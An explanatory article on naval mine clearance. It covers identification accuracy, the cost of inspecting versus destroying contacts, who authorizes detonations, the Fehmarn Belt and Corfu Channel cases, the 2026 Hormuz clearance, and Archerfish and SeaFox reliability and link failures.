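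Image detail was measured in resolvable cycles, the number of pairs of light and dark stripes that would fit across the object if the stripes were just wide enough for the viewer to tell apart. Observers named half the objects correctly at 2.1 cycles and 90% at about 8.5. For an object a metre across, the stripes would be about 24 centimetres wide at 2.1 cycles and about 6 centimetres wide at 8.5.

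Taylor and Cordes fitted a curve to the results:

P = x^1.73 / (1 + x^1.73), where x = N / 2.1

Here P is the probability of a correct identification and N is the number of cycles across the object. At 2.1 cycles, x is 1 and P is one half. Doubling the detail to 4.2 cycles raises P to about 77%, and doubling it again to 8.4 raises P to about 92%. So going from a bad picture to a fair one helps a lot, but gaining the last few percentage points takes much more detail. An operator can often get that detail by moving the vehicle closer, if the water and the current allow it.

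These percentages do not measure the accuracy of a SeaFox crew. The objects appear to be the same set that *Probability of identification cycle criterion (N50/N90) for underwater mine target acquisition* (Driggers, Taylor and Krapels, 2007) describes as eight mines and four other things. An observer who confused one mine with another therefore got a wrong answer, although a crew making that mistake would still know it had found a mine. The observers also worked from still pictures, whereas an operator can circle the object.

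Other features of the experiment made the task easier than the real one. The objects were clean models, and the observers knew that each had to be one of twelve they had studied. A real seabed has objects that no observer has trained on. The scores are also averages across all 13 observers, so they don't show how much individuals differed. I would trust the shape of the curve more than any single number on it.

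### Two kinds of mistake

If an operator mistakes a harmless object for a mine, the crew usually loses only a charge and some time, plus the vehicle if it is an expendable neutralizer. An Archerfish, one such neutralizer, costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to gCaptain.

Mistaking a mine for a harmless object is much worse. Kady and colleagues explain that a force must identify each mine-like contact as a mine or a harmless object before its commander can declare a route clear. The mistake therefore helps to open the route, and ships then sail over the mine. Later survey crews may ignore the echo because it is recorded as a pipe or a rock. The first few ships might not reveal the mistake either, since a mine with a ship counter may not detonate until several have passed.

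This is a good reason to treat a doubtful object as a possible mine, but an enemy can increase the work this caution requires. The National Research Council points out that a few real mines can make an effective minefield where the seabed is already rough and full of mine-like objects. The enemy can also add dummy mines.

How far to trust a report of "mine" also depends on how many mines there are. Hammond and colleagues assume that operators recognize 99% of mines and wrongly call 2% of harmless objects mines. These are assumptions for a model, not measurements. In their example, a given patch of seabed two metres square has a 0.003% chance of containing a mine. A mine-like sonar contact raises that to about 21%, and identification as a mine raises it to 93%:

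(0.21 × 0.99) / (0.21 × 0.99 + 0.79 × 0.02) ≈ 0.93

The numerator is the chance that the contact is a mine and the operator recognizes it. The denominator adds the chance that the contact is harmless and the operator calls it a mine. If only 10% of contacts are mines, the same operator's report of "mine" is right about 85% of the time. The operator is just as skilled, but more of the contacts are harmless objects that could be mistaken for mines.

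Kady and colleagues found that equipment malfunctions affected their results considerably more than misidentification did. They measured effectiveness as the number of mines destroyed per weapon used, and in this comparison combined it with the time taken. Neither quantity includes the damage to a ship that hits a mine the operator passed over, so the finding does not by itself show that a navy should put reliable vehicles ahead of good pictures.

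### One hundred contacts

Suppose a force has 100 mine-like contacts, 10 of which are mines. A crew inspects each contact with a reusable vehicle, taking 10 to 12 minutes per contact and making no mistakes. The inspections take about 17 to 20 hours, and the crew uses 10 charges instead of the 100 it would use to destroy every contact without looking.

If each charge is a whole vehicle, ninety extra would probably cost well over a million dollars at Archerfish prices. They would also be hard to store. The German plan for SeaFox gave each ship racks for 24 expendable vehicles, so 100 would fill the racks of four ships with four left over. A helicopter carrying four Archerfish would need 25 trips. Skipping the inspection also wouldn't save all of those 17 to 20 hours, because a vehicle still has to travel to each object and find it.

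The saving depends on few of the contacts being mines. If 50 of the 100 were mines, the crew would spend the same time looking and save only 50 charges. Ten in a hundred is a plausible guess, since four of the 26 objects that HMS Middleton's crew identified in its two Mediterranean exercises were mines. The clearance of the Strait of Hormuz should provide a better figure, but Admiral Brad Cooper did not say how many mines American forces had removed when he announced in August 2026 that they had cleared the transit routes (Slayton, 2026, *Navy has cleared mines from the Strait of Hormuz, CENTCOM says*).

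The 17 to 20 hours also leave out a good deal:

- **Destroying the mines.** The crew needs ten more runs with an armed vehicle. At 10 to 12 minutes each, that adds nearly two hours.
- **Moving between contacts.** If the ship takes ten minutes to reach each new position, the total rises by another 16 or 17 hours.
- **Recharging.** Naval Technology gives SeaFox an endurance of up to 100 minutes, which is enough for eight to ten inspections. The crew would need 10 to 13 full batteries, although with several vehicles it could use one while another recharged.
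- **Failed runs.** In US tests, only 65% of the Archerfish vehicles launched gave the operator a chance to identify and neutralize a mine, according to DOT&E. If the inspection vehicle did no better, 100 successful inspections would take about 154 runs, or 26 to 31 hours if a failed run lasted as long as a good one.

The 65% success rate is an average for a helicopter system that often lost its fibre-optic link and had the most failures against bottom targets, so a ship's crew might do better. Failed runs would also increase the number of armed vehicles needed. At the same rate, a crew that destroyed every object without looking first would need about 154, while a crew that looked first would need about 15.

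The example's most generous assumption is that the operator is always right. With the error rates that Hammond and colleagues assume, the operator would call about two of the 90 harmless objects mines, so the crew would use roughly 12 charges. That hardly matters. The chance of passing over a mine matters more, and it grows quickly as recognition gets worse:

| Share of mines the operator recognizes | Average number missed out of 10 | Chance of missing at least one |
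|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 40% |
| 90% | 1 | 65% |

These figures treat each mistake as independent, but mistakes may come in groups, because mines of the same type laid on the same day will probably be covered in the same weed.

A crew that destroys every contact cannot make this mistake, though some of its charges may fail. Looking first saves charges but adds some risk for the ships that follow. A crew can reduce that risk by also using charges on the objects it is unsure about. If 20 of the 90 harmless objects looked doubtful, it would use 30 charges, still 70 fewer than if it had not looked.

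## Who decides to destroy the object and what they weigh

An operator can identify a mine on the screen, but the decision to destroy it also depends on things the camera may not show, such as a nearby gas pipeline, a tanker due in half an hour, or objections from the country that owns the waters. The decision therefore belongs, at least formally, to someone further up the chain of command.

### From the operator to the commander

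The person at the controls may be fairly junior. Enlisted aircrew in the cabin of the MH-60S helicopter steer the Archerfish, make the final identification and destroy the mine, according to *Efficacy Evaluation of Current and Future Naval Mine Warfare Neutralization Method*, a Naval Postgraduate School report by Kady and colleagues.

The operator answers to the ship's captain, or to a detachment leader if the team works from a helicopter or a small boat. That officer should know where the divers and boats are and which ships are approaching, and can delay a shot because of any of them. The mine countermeasures commander is above the captain and directs the whole clearance. Kady and colleagues leave the decision to neutralize to this commander, whether a minehunting ship or a helicopter does the work.

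Kady and colleagues, six master's students including three Navy lieutenants, inferred this sequence of events and checked parts of it with serving officers. They explain that the specific tactics and procedures of mine warfare are generally classified. Most of the techniques that Navy divers use on mines are also classified.

In one account of the littoral combat ship, a fast American warship that carries interchangeable equipment, the commander decides early in the process. A helicopter searches the area with a laser and returns to the ship to change equipment, while analysts go through the data and plot the mines. The commander then decides whether those mines need to be neutralized, and the helicopter takes off again. An operator sees each object on camera only after this decision, then identifies it and destroys it.

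If practice follows this description, the commander approves a list of positions before anyone has looked at the objects, and that approval is conditional on the operator's identification. Kady and colleagues do not describe any call back to the commander after the operator sees the picture and before the explosion.

### Approval for one mine or for many

A commander can approve the destruction of mines one at a time or give permission in advance, either for everything in an area or for every mine of a certain type. An advance order might tell the operator to destroy any moored contact mine in the northern lane but report any bottom mine within 500 metres of the pipeline. The operator then has to judge whether an object is a mine and whether it fits the description in the order. Kady and colleagues give no rule for choosing between the two methods.

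In *Sprengungen von Munitionsaltlasten und Kampfmitteln in Meeresschutzgebieten* (2019), a written answer to questions from Green members of parliament, the German government explains how federal authorities choose between recovering old munitions and detonating them in the water. They decide case by case, and the choice depends on the judgment of the munitions specialists on the spot. This delegates the choice of method to people who can see the object, but the government does not say who decides that a munition must be removed or destroyed.

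Approving the destruction of mines in advance saves time, but the saving may be small. In the earlier example, inspecting 100 contacts, ten of them mines, took 17 to 20 hours. A ten-minute call to the commander for each mine would add an hour and forty minutes. The delay matters more when the vehicle at the mine is a SeaFox C, because ten minutes is a tenth of its maximum endurance. Advance approval also helps when radio contact is poor or when an enemy might locate a ship by its transmissions.

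A commander who approves destruction in advance loses the chance to notice something odd about a particular mine. An operator with permission to destroy "any mine in the lane" has little reason to report an unfamiliar casing unless the order asks for such reports. A human is still in the loop, since the operator approves each engagement, but the operator may be the only person who approves it after seeing the object.

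### What else a force can do with a mine

Destroying the mine is one choice among several. According to Kady and colleagues, a minehunting ship that has located a suspicious object can send a vehicle to confirm what it is, call in divers, sweep the area, or pass the position to a helicopter. They say the choice depends on the threat in the region, the types of mine known to be there, civilian traffic, and the positions of shipping lanes and territorial waters.

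If there is room, leaving the object in place and routing ships around it takes the fewest resources. The United States did something like this in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, sending tankers along a southern lane close to Oman while its forces cleared the middle of the strait. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reports that more than 500 ships used that lane in 30 days. Iranian drones or missiles hit about 2% of them. Rerouting also confines ships to a narrower, more predictable route, and a mine that breaks its mooring may drift into it.

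A commander may want a mine recovered rather than destroyed, because an intact mine reveals its settings and can be evidence of who laid it. Recovery is slow and requires someone to handle live explosives, so a commander would normally want only one or two mines from a field.

German authorities always assess whether they can tow old munitions to shallow water or to land before they resort to an underwater explosion, according to *A report by the Federal Agency for Nature Conservation shows that harbour*, a statement from the environment ministry (BMUV). The ministry adds that some mines and detonators are in too bad a state to move.

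Kady and colleagues think divers are likely to be sent to floating mines, shallow moored mines and mines whose cables a vehicle has already cut. But Lieutenant Commander James Carpenter of the Royal Navy said that a fundamental principle of bomb disposal is to "use remote means whenever possible". Schuler quotes him from a Royal Navy statement made when the service sent its new Defender vehicle to the Middle East.

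A commander who knows that a lane contains many mines that sweeping can set off may prefer to sweep the lane rather than deal with the mines one at a time. A sweep cannot spare a particular object, so it suits an open channel better than one with pipelines in it.

### Pipelines, wrecks and passing ships

A commander has to plan for the largest explosion the mine could produce, because a small disposal charge may only split the case but may also set off several hundred kilograms of explosive. According to the Bundesregierung, German scientists found a crater about 5 metres wide and 1.5 metres deep at one site on a reef where a British wartime mine had exploded. The blast had destroyed plants and animals for 10 to 30 metres around it. A cable two metres from that mine would have been inside the crater. A pipeline 20 metres away might survive, but its owner would reasonably want an inspection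 before pumping gas through it again.

In water with one foot of visibility, the operator cannot see even a large pipeline a few metres from the mine on camera, so the commander depends on charts. If contact 27 lies close to a charted pipeline, the sensible order is to move the mine first or to use a method less likely to set off its main charge. If the pipeline is out of use, protecting it might not justify the extra risk to divers.

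If a mine lies near a wreck, the charge used to destroy it could also detonate munitions on board the wreck. *Don't Blast* (Maser and Strehse, 2020) lists sunken ships carrying munitions among the sources of explosives on the seabed. The wreck may also contain fuel or the remains of its crew. A commander with no urgent need to open that stretch of water therefore has good reason to mark the mine and leave it.

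Passing ships are easier to deal with because the force can close the area, wait for traffic to clear and then fire. In German waters beyond the territorial sea, the navy arranges this with the waterways and shipping administration, which can use its policing powers to keep vessels away, according to the German federal government. Waiting is harder with an expendable neutralizer, because its battery could run out before a slow tanker clears the area.

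### Forty-two mines in the Fehmarn Belt

The Fehmarn Belt is a narrow strait between Germany and Denmark. Between 28 and 31 August 2019, a NATO minehunting group that included a German unit blew up 42 British bottom mines from the Second World War in a nature reserve there. The identification was not in dispute. Surveyors had found about 80 objects in the area in 2016 and identified 41 of them as British mines, and by November 2019 the number had risen to 46. (The Bundesregierung also writes that a state bomb disposal service had dealt with 24 of the mines, and does not explain how that left 42 for the NATO group.)

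The argument for destroying the mines was safety. They lay along a busy shipping route, and BMUV describes a concern that they might explode by themselves. A study for the state bomb disposal service had confirmed that the ageing explosive made this type of mine more dangerous to ships' crews. The Bundesregierung added that the NATO group's presence offered an immediate opportunity to remove the danger.

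The Green members of parliament had already argued that the navy could not plead imminent danger because, according to annual reports on munitions in German waters, surveyors had identified these mines in September 2016. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that NABU, a German conservation group, also accused the navy of failing to consult the environmental authorities. German law requires public bodies to inform those authorities about measures that may affect nature and to let them comment. The German government confirmed that blowing up mines at sea is such a measure. When the members of parliament asked whether the navy had broken the law, the government answered that preventing danger and protecting nature are competing legal interests that have to be balanced in each case.

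It did not say who had done the balancing. The members of parliament also asked about the chain of command. The government replied that a NATO mine countermeasures exercise needs no permission from the waterways administration, and otherwise referred them to an introduction that does not mention the chain of command. BMUV says the navy did consult the waterways administration beforehand. The conservation agency responsible for the reserve apparently had no part in the decision.

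That agency then studied the consequences. *Auswirkungen der Sprengungen von Seeminen im Naturschutzgebiet „Fehmarnbelt“ Ende August 2019* (Wölfing, Liebschner and colleagues, 2020) examines three kinds of evidence about harbour porpoises, small whales that navigate and find food by echo.

They first assessed the noise from the blasts. Germany limits construction noise at sea to a sound exposure of 160 decibels, above which a porpoise may lose some hearing for a day or more. The agency's underwater recorders were built for ordinary background noise, and the blasts overloaded them in 34 of 36 measurements, so the readings are minimum values. Even so, blasts exceeded the limit as far as 20 kilometres away. In a deliberately cautious model, nearly all of the 42 explosions raised noise above the limit across about two thirds of the reserve.

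The navy had used its standard measures to scare porpoises away, but devices that record porpoise clicks detected the animals within 15 minutes of at least five detonations. Around the last recorded explosion, on 31 August, one device registered porpoises in 13 separate minutes.

The evidence from dead animals is less clear. People found 41 dead porpoises on the Baltic coast of Schleswig-Holstein in September and October 2019. That was far more than the 17 found the year before but fewer than the 55 found in 2016, so the total alone proves little. Veterinarians examined 24 carcasses in good enough condition. Eight had injuries that pointed to an explosion or another extremely loud noise, and no other finding that would explain the death. Two more had similar injuries along with signs of a fishing net or a blow.

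DW's *Germany* reported that at least eight porpoises had died from damage to their hearing organs. Wölfing and colleagues call the eight suspected cases. They could not clearly link them to the August detonations because the carcasses came ashore over nearly three months and the recorders picked up what were almost certainly more explosions in November. The noise measurements are stronger evidence because they show, without relying on the carcasses, that the blasts could injure porpoises across most of the reserve.

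The danger from the mines was a good reason to destroy them, but a much weaker reason to do it in that particular week. The explosions took place in the season when porpoises raise their calves, in the area where observers see more mothers with calves than anywhere else in the German Baltic. The mines had already lain there for three years after they were identified, and a few more months would probably have added little risk. The delay would have given the navy time to arrange a bubble curtain, a screen of air bubbles that weakens the shock wave. The German government calls this the best available technique, but did not say whether the navy had used one.

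Such a consultation has to take place before the exercise. On 31 August the German unit set off nine explosions in about ten hours, two of them 35 minutes apart, and nobody could have asked a conservation agency about each mine at that pace. The mines' positions had been on file for years, so one conversation beforehand could have covered all 42.

Leaving the mines in place harms wildlife too. Maser and Strehse argue that blowing up old munitions where they lie increases the hazard to the sea and to people who eat seafood, but they also describe how corroding cases leak toxic chemicals even without an explosion. *Current species protection does not serve its porpoise*, a review of threats to the Baltic's porpoises, gives an estimate of 175,000 mines laid in that sea during the two world wars, a large share of them probably still on the bottom. According to BMUV, since 2019 the German navy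 has bought acoustic devices to drive animals away, and three ministries have set up a working group to write common rules. One proposal is to ban detonations while porpoises are breeding or raising young.

### The Corfu Channel and other countries' waters

Nobody questioned the ships' right to be in the Fehmarn Belt, but that question did arise in 1946 in the channel between the Greek island of Corfu and Albania. On 22 October two British destroyers, HMS Saumarez and HMS Volage, struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died.

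Britain wanted to sweep the channel, but Albania answered on 31 October that it would consent only if the ships stayed outside its territorial waters. The international board supervising postwar mine clearance then approved a sweep, on condition that Albania consented. Britain told Albania on 10 November that the sweep would begin two days later. Albania protested against this unilateral decision and proposed that a mixed commission first decide which waters counted as the channel. The Royal Navy went ahead on 12 and 13 November and cut loose 22 moored mines.

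Before the International Court of Justice, Britain mainly argued that it had needed to secure the mines as evidence before the minelayers or the Albanian authorities could remove them, and that it had acted to protect itself because Albania had done nothing about the danger. In April 1949 the court rejected both arguments and held unanimously that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty. The judges accepted that Albania's failure to act after the explosions counted in Britain's favour, and they considered the declaration of the violation a sufficient remedy.

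On the larger issue, the court held Albania responsible for the explosions by 11 votes to 5, because nobody could have laid the minefield without Albania's knowledge and Albania had warned no one. The court never established who laid the mines. It also found, by 14 votes to 2, that the destroyers had been entitled to sail through the channel on 22 October. A navy may therefore have the right to pass through a strait but not to clear it of mines, even when the mines have already killed people.

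The court held that the sweep was unlawful but relied on the evidence it produced. The facts the court treated as established included a newly laid field of German-type moored mines where the destroyers had been hit. Britain could show this because sweeping had brought the mines to the surface, and it had taken some to Malta for examination.

A modern force that sends an expendable neutralizer to every mine would destroy physical evidence and have much less to show a court. Its video could establish the type of mine and perhaps how much weed had grown on it, but not the serial numbers inside the case or the condition of the mooring and the explosive. A commander who expects a dispute over who laid a minefield should therefore set aside a mine for recovery before giving a general order to destroy the rest.

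### What is known about the Hormuz clearance

The 2026 clearance of the Strait of Hormuz is the largest recent test of these decisions, but the public knows very little about how they were made. The fullest account is an early September Financial Times report based on people familiar with the operation. Israel Hayom's *Secret Navy SEAL operation in Strait of Hormuz revealed* (2026) and hromadske's *US Navy carried out secret four-month mine-clearing operation in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) summarize it. Small teams worked from inflatable boats, mostly at night, while robotic boats and underwater vehicles searched with sonar. The three American minesweepers normally based in the Gulf had been elsewhere since at least early June.

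American officials have confirmed the operation and its general outline, but many details come from only one party or conflict with another account.

| Claim | Who made it | What supports or contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Iran laid about 80 mines in the main lanes | International Maritime Organization, June | Reuters had earlier reported about a dozen, according to gCaptain |
| Underwater drones found more than 100 suspected mines | Axios | No published count of how many were real |
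| Navy divers, SEALs and aircraft cleared them | Admiral Brad Cooper, quoted by Janes | Axios reports that the military hired private companies to remove or detonate the mines |
| The recognized shipping lanes are free of Iranian mines | Admiral Cooper | Shipowners told the Financial Times that they believed this of the southern part |
| All mines are gone from the strait's international waters | President Trump | Cooper claimed only the lanes, and Iran rejected Trump's claim |

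On the day of Trump's announcement, a maritime information centre directed by the US Navy warned of a continued risk from drifting or uncharted mines, according to hromadske. A clear lane can also be mined within a week. Stephen N R reports that on 30 August American forces struck launchers on Iran's Larak Island that they said were about to fire new mines into the strait. Pavithran (2026) reports in *US commander reveals what he saw — and did not see — in Hormuz* that the US military still described the lanes as open at the end of October.

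The conflicting numbers affect how the work should be judged. If 80 of the roughly 100 suspected objects were mines, a team that blew up everything would have wasted only about one charge in five, and a commander could easily have approved the whole list at once. If only a dozen were mines, the team would have used nearly nine in ten charges on rocks and debris.

None of these accounts identifies who approved a detonation. Bill Hamblet, a retired Navy captain, comes closest with his description of a diver swimming to the mine and attaching a charge, but he was explaining how such work usually goes and had not taken part. His description fits equally well whether the team leader has permission in advance for every mine in the lane or the diver places the charge, returns to the boat and waits while someone radios for approval.

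If private companies did some of the work, the chain of authority is even harder to guess, because a contractor's employee is not under a ship's captain as a sailor is. Axios does not report the contract terms. The contract could require a naval officer to approve each explosion, or it could pay the company to clear an area and let its staff make each decision.

The Strait of Hormuz is only about 21 nautical miles wide at its narrowest, and Iran and Oman each claim 12 nautical miles of territorial sea. Ships have a right of passage through that stretch, but it has no international waters in the ordinary sense, though Trump spoke of mines in "international waters". According to Stephen N R, Iran said it had placed some of its mines in Omani waters. Under the reasoning of the 1949 Corfu Channel judgment, American teams working there would have needed either Oman's consent or an argument from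 the law of war, which Britain lacked against Albania because the two countries were at peace.

Oman may well have agreed in private, since it had an interest in open lanes and the Americans were escorting ships along its coast. But on the day Trump announced that the mines were gone, Oman's foreign minister was in Tehran, and Oman and Iran issued a joint statement about a framework for clearing them.

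## Firing the charge, and what happens when the link fails

After an officer approves the destruction of a mine, the operator must still position the charge and send the firing command. With an expendable neutralizer, both steps depend on the vehicle's fibre-optic cable, which often failed in US tests of the Archerfish.

### From approval to explosion

The ship or helicopter has to be a safe distance away before the charge is fired. The warhead on a SeaFox weighs only 1.5 kilograms, according to Fakenews.pl, a Polish fact-checking site, so the distance depends mainly on the size of the mine.

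The operator then has to aim the shaped charge. DOT&E found in its 2004 report on a SeaFox system for helicopters that the warhead was lethal against mines comparable to two American moored types, provided it exploded in the correct firing position. BAE Systems says Archerfish can move around the mine and take pictures from several angles, which gives the operator some choice of where to aim.

Safety interlocks guard against an explosion in the wrong place by blocking firing until a condition is met, such as a minimum distance from the launching craft. An interlock can stop a shot that an officer has authorized, but meeting its condition doesn't replace that authorization. According to DOT&E's 2015 report, Archerfish's interlocks prevent it from destroying mines near the surface, because fragments, blast and surging water could hit the helicopter hovering above.

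When the operator gives the command, the vehicle explodes and the picture disappears. This also happens to the picture if the fibre breaks, so a blank screen doesn't prove that the charge went off. On USS Sentry in 2016, the explosion shook the ship slightly before the pilot went back to inspect the damage. According to the US Navy's account, the pilot "is ultimately responsible for putting ordnance on target", although the rest of the team helps.

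Suppose the crew at contact 27 gives the command, the screen goes blank and nobody feels an explosion. The charge may have gone off too far away to feel, or the command may never have arrived, leaving a live warhead beside a live mine. The crew has to send another vehicle to find out, and its operator should approach as if both the warhead and the mine could explode.

### Two minehunters off Libya

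In spring 2011, Muammar Gaddafi's forces were besieging the Libyan port of Misrata, which depended on ships for food and medicine. On 29 April the crew of a French frigate saw four small boats laying mines in the approach to the harbour, according to Think Defence, a British defence website. HMS Brocklesby, a British minehunter serving with NATO, found one of the mines with its sonar and destroyed it with a SeaFox.

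*Royal Navy clears Libyan harbour mine*, published by the UK Ministry of Defence on 5 May, reports that the mine was buoyant, held more than 100 kilograms of explosive and was a mile (1.6 kilometres) from the harbour entrance. Gaddafi's men had taken it out to sea on an inflatable dinghy. Brocklesby's captain, Lieutenant Commander James Byron, said that the crew had worked within sight and range of guns on the shore. The vehicle let the ship keep its distance from the mine but did not protect the ship from the artillery.

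The crew had an unusual advantage in identifying the mine, since witnesses had just seen boats laying mines there. A mine-like contact in that approach was much more likely to be a mine than one on an ordinary littered seabed. The ministry does not name the person who approved the shot or say how many vehicles the crew used.

A second British minehunter, HMS Bangor, had a less urgent job off Tobruk that autumn. The UK Ministry of Defence's *HMS Bangor destroys bombs off Libya* reports that the ship's sonar team saw several mine-sized objects, two of which turned out to be weapons. One was a heavily corroded 2,000-pound (907-kilogram) mine at a depth of 145 metres, and the other was a torpedo. The crew used Bangor's SeaFox as a charge-laying vehicle, dropping a demolition charge at each weapon. Although both weapons were old and their firing mechanisms had corroded, the captain, Lieutenant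 Commander Neil Marriott, thought it right to destroy them because something could still have set them off by accident.

### What a broken cable takes away

The fibre carries both the picture and the commands, and what the crew loses in a break depends on when it happens.

If the fibre breaks before the operator has seen the object clearly, nobody can identify it, and it stays on the chart as a mine-like contact. If the fibre breaks after identification, the recording still shows a mine, and an officer could study it and approve the shot. But the crew can no longer fire that vehicle or see whether a diver has since swum into the area. If the officer has already approved the shot, the crew can't act on that approval until another vehicle arrives.

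In each case the mine survives if the warhead needs a command to explode. Losing the link to a vehicle that has already laid its charge is less of a problem, because the crew may still be able to fire the charge with a sound or radio signal.

The crew then has to decide whether the first approval covers the replacement vehicle. A commander could reasonably let it stand, since it was approval to destroy the mine, whichever vehicle was used. But the operator should identify the object again. Contact 27 had two echoes thirty yards apart, so the second vehicle might arrive at the other one. It might also find the first vehicle, whose warhead nobody has confirmed is safe.

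### How Archerfish performed in tests

The fullest public evidence on link failure comes from DOT&E's fiscal 2015 and 2016 reports on the helicopter-launched Archerfish, which describe equipment and tests now about ten years old.

The Navy required 85% of the vehicles it launched to give the operator a chance to identify and neutralize a mine, but on average only 65% did, according to DOT&E. During tests from shore in 2014, loss of the fibre-optic link was the main cause of failed attack runs, and it happened in a wide range of conditions, including fairly benign ones.

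The Navy blamed the composition of the seabed, presumably because the fibre catches or chafes on a rough bottom. DOT&E replied that the seabed in the test area was not significantly different from that in some places where crews might have to work. So even if the Navy was right about the cause, it had given no reason to expect better results in a real operation.

Crews got their best results with Archerfish in a trial aboard the littoral combat ship USS Independence between April and August 2015. Conditions were more favourable than before, and the Navy had decided to avoid most targets on the bottom, which had previously caused the most failures, so DOT&E did not credit the vehicle with the improvement. A Navy test squadron had concluded after trials in 2013 that Archerfish was ineffective in swift currents.

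The helicopter system also failed. On average, it had one failure serious enough to stop its mission for every seven vehicles launched, or every 5.9 flight hours. This figure covers the helicopter, its winch and towing gear, and the launcher, but evidently not the vehicles, since about one in three of those failed. DOT&E calculated a 50% chance that the helicopter and its towing equipment would complete three 2.5-hour flights in a day without such a failure, and a 25% chance for six flights over two days. Each littoral combat ship relied on a single helicopter for this work.

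Archerfish also could not attack mines moored above a certain depth, a limit that better reliability would not have removed. In some likely scenarios, most of the mines would have been too shallow, and divers from another unit would have had to deal with them. The buoyant mine off Misrata might well have been too shallow for Archerfish.

DOT&E told Congress in June 2016 that the helicopter would not be effective in combat with this equipment. A month later the Navy gave the Archerfish safety team an award, according to NAVSEA's *Archerfish team receives Secretary of the Navy's Safety Integration in Acquisition Award* (2016). The two judgments are compatible because a warhead that doesn't explode when the fibre breaks behaves safely but leaves the mine in place.

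### How many launches for twenty contacts

Suppose a crew has to inspect and, where necessary, destroy 20 objects with armed vehicles, and it sends another vehicle whenever one fails. If every launch has the same chance of working, whatever happened to the others, the average number of launches is the number of contacts divided by that chance:

20 / 0.65 ≈ 31

20 / 0.85 ≈ 24

A crew that takes the average number of vehicles will often run out, so a careful planner would take more.

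| | 65% of vehicles work | 85% of vehicles work |
|---|---|---|
| Average launches for 20 contacts | 31 | 24 |
| Vehicles needed for a 90% chance of finishing | 36 | 26 |
| Average number of failed vehicles | 11 | 4 |
| Helicopter loads of four, for the average number of launches | 8 | 6 |

If the Navy planned for an 85% success rate and got 65%, a crew with 24 vehicles would have about a 4% chance of finishing all 20 contacts. With one serious system failure for every seven launches, the crew could also expect four or five interruptions during 31 launches for repairs to the helicopter, winch or launcher.

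The trial on USS Independence provides a rough check on the 65% success rate. Crews launched 107 inert vehicles at 66 targets, or about 1.6 per target, and a 65% rate would predict about 1.5. DOT&E doesn't say that the crews succeeded against all 66, so the match may be partly luck.

The weakest assumption is that launches are independent. A seabed that breaks one fibre will probably break the next one sent to the same place. Suppose ten of the contacts lie on smooth sand, where 85% of vehicles work, and ten lie among rocks, where 45% do. The average rate is still 65%, but the crew now needs about 34 launches, 22 of them among the rocks. After two or three failures at the same object, a sensible commander would stop sending vehicles and ask for a diver.

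The 65% figure also measures opportunities rather than successful shots, and an operator with a good picture can still aim badly. If one shot in five left the mine working, the average number of launches needed for 20 mines would rise from 31 to about 38.

### Ten years without the final test

In November 2016 the Navy declared that Archerfish had reached initial operational capability, meaning that a unit has the equipment and training to use it on missions. The system's requirements defined this step as successfully completing an operational test, but the Navy had not completed one, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Acquisition of the Navy’s Mine Countermeasures Mission Package* (2018).

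The Navy disagreed with the Department of Defense Inspector General's criticism. It said that Archerfish had met or exceeded its primary requirements in tests, and that the Navy needed replacements for the minehunting ships and helicopters it was about to retire. Navy officials also argued that training squadrons were the best place to find faults, and said the squadrons had reported no problems. The lack of reported problems is weak evidence, because the Navy had delivered only one Archerfish system to the fleet since the declaration. The Inspector General also reported DOT&E's view that the Navy's 2015 results were incorrect because the Navy had left out some data.

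The Navy could have bought some vehicles and still finished the test. It needed a replacement, and a vehicle that works 65% of the time is better than none, but it also needs to know the success rate to decide how many vehicles each ship should carry.

Something similar had happened with the earlier SeaFox system for helicopters. It did not meet its goals for reliability and for neutralizing mines, so the program's sponsor lowered those goals in January 2003. According to DOT&E, the Navy then replaced the planned operational test with a shorter one, in which the system met the lower goals.

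In *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*, from its annual report for fiscal year 2025, DOT&E reports that the Navy had supplied some data from the fleet's use of Archerfish, but too little to judge whether the ship's minehunting equipment was effective. DOT&E also could not reassess the low reliability it had found in 2016. The program office had said it did not intend to carry out the missing evaluation. Archerfish may have improved a good deal since 2016, but the most recent public reliability figure is still 65%.

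DOT&E published this in March 2026, as Iran was reportedly beginning to mine the Strait of Hormuz. The littoral combat ships that had replaced the minesweepers in Bahrain the year before have aluminium hulls and must stay outside mined water, so they depend on helicopters and uncrewed craft to enter it. Anthony Cowden, a retired captain who served with a minesweeper, told Military Times (2026) he was worried because the new equipment was unproven in combat. Mike Sparks, who commanded a minesweeper in the Persian Gulf, had also been a critic but now expected the equipment to succeed. The head of the Navy, Admiral Caudle, defended it a few weeks later in Navy Times' *Minesweeping technology in the Middle East is a very good package* (2026).

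The Hormuz clearance could have settled some of this, but the published accounts give no results for Archerfish.

### An armed vehicle that nobody controls

A designer has to decide in advance where an armed vehicle will go when it loses contact with its operator, and what will happen to its warhead.

If the fibre snaps, the vehicle could stop and hover, but the fibre won't reconnect and the battery will eventually run out. The vehicle could float to the surface, where the crew has a better chance of finding it, but then a warhead is drifting among ships and small boats, and somebody has to lift it out of the water. If the vehicle sinks, it stays clear of passing hulls but becomes another mine-like contact for the next sonar survey, and a fishing net might pick it up.

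Any of these responses to a lost link is much safer if the warhead also disarms itself. The designer could instead have the vehicle explode when it loses contact, which would leave no live warhead behind. But a broken cable would then have the same effect as an order to fire, and the warhead would explode at a moment no person had chosen, without anyone seeing what was nearby.

The best documented case began on 6 November 2015, when surveyors making an annual inspection of the Nord Stream gas pipelines found a munition close to one of them, in Sweden's economic zone about 120 kilometres from the island of Gotland. The pipeline company shut off the gas to that line as a precaution. On 12 November it announced that the Swedish Armed Forces had cleared the object and that gas was flowing again (Nord Stream, 2015).

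The company didn't say what the object was, but on 17 November the Swedish Armed Forces identified it as one of their own SeaFox vehicles. It had gone missing during an exercise in the spring of 2014 when its cable broke, so it had been in the sea for about a year and a half. *What Do We Know About the Drone ‘SEAFOX’*, from the Georgian fact-checking site Myth Detector, summarizes the military's statement. There is little reason to doubt the main facts, since the pipeline's operator reported the find and the vehicle's owner identified it.

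Before the vehicle was identified, Jesper Stolpe of the Swedish Armed Forces said it seemed to carry an explosive charge that could damage the pipeline. But the wire needed to control the vehicle and trigger the charge had been cut, which made it fairly harmless, according to a Radio Sweden report reproduced in the University of Plymouth's *Armed Mine Disposal Vehicle Found Near Gas Pipeline in the Baltic Sea* (2015). The later Swedish statement said the vehicle had a built-in function that neutralized it. Fakenews.pl, citing the same statement, says the charge disarmed automatically after the cable failed.

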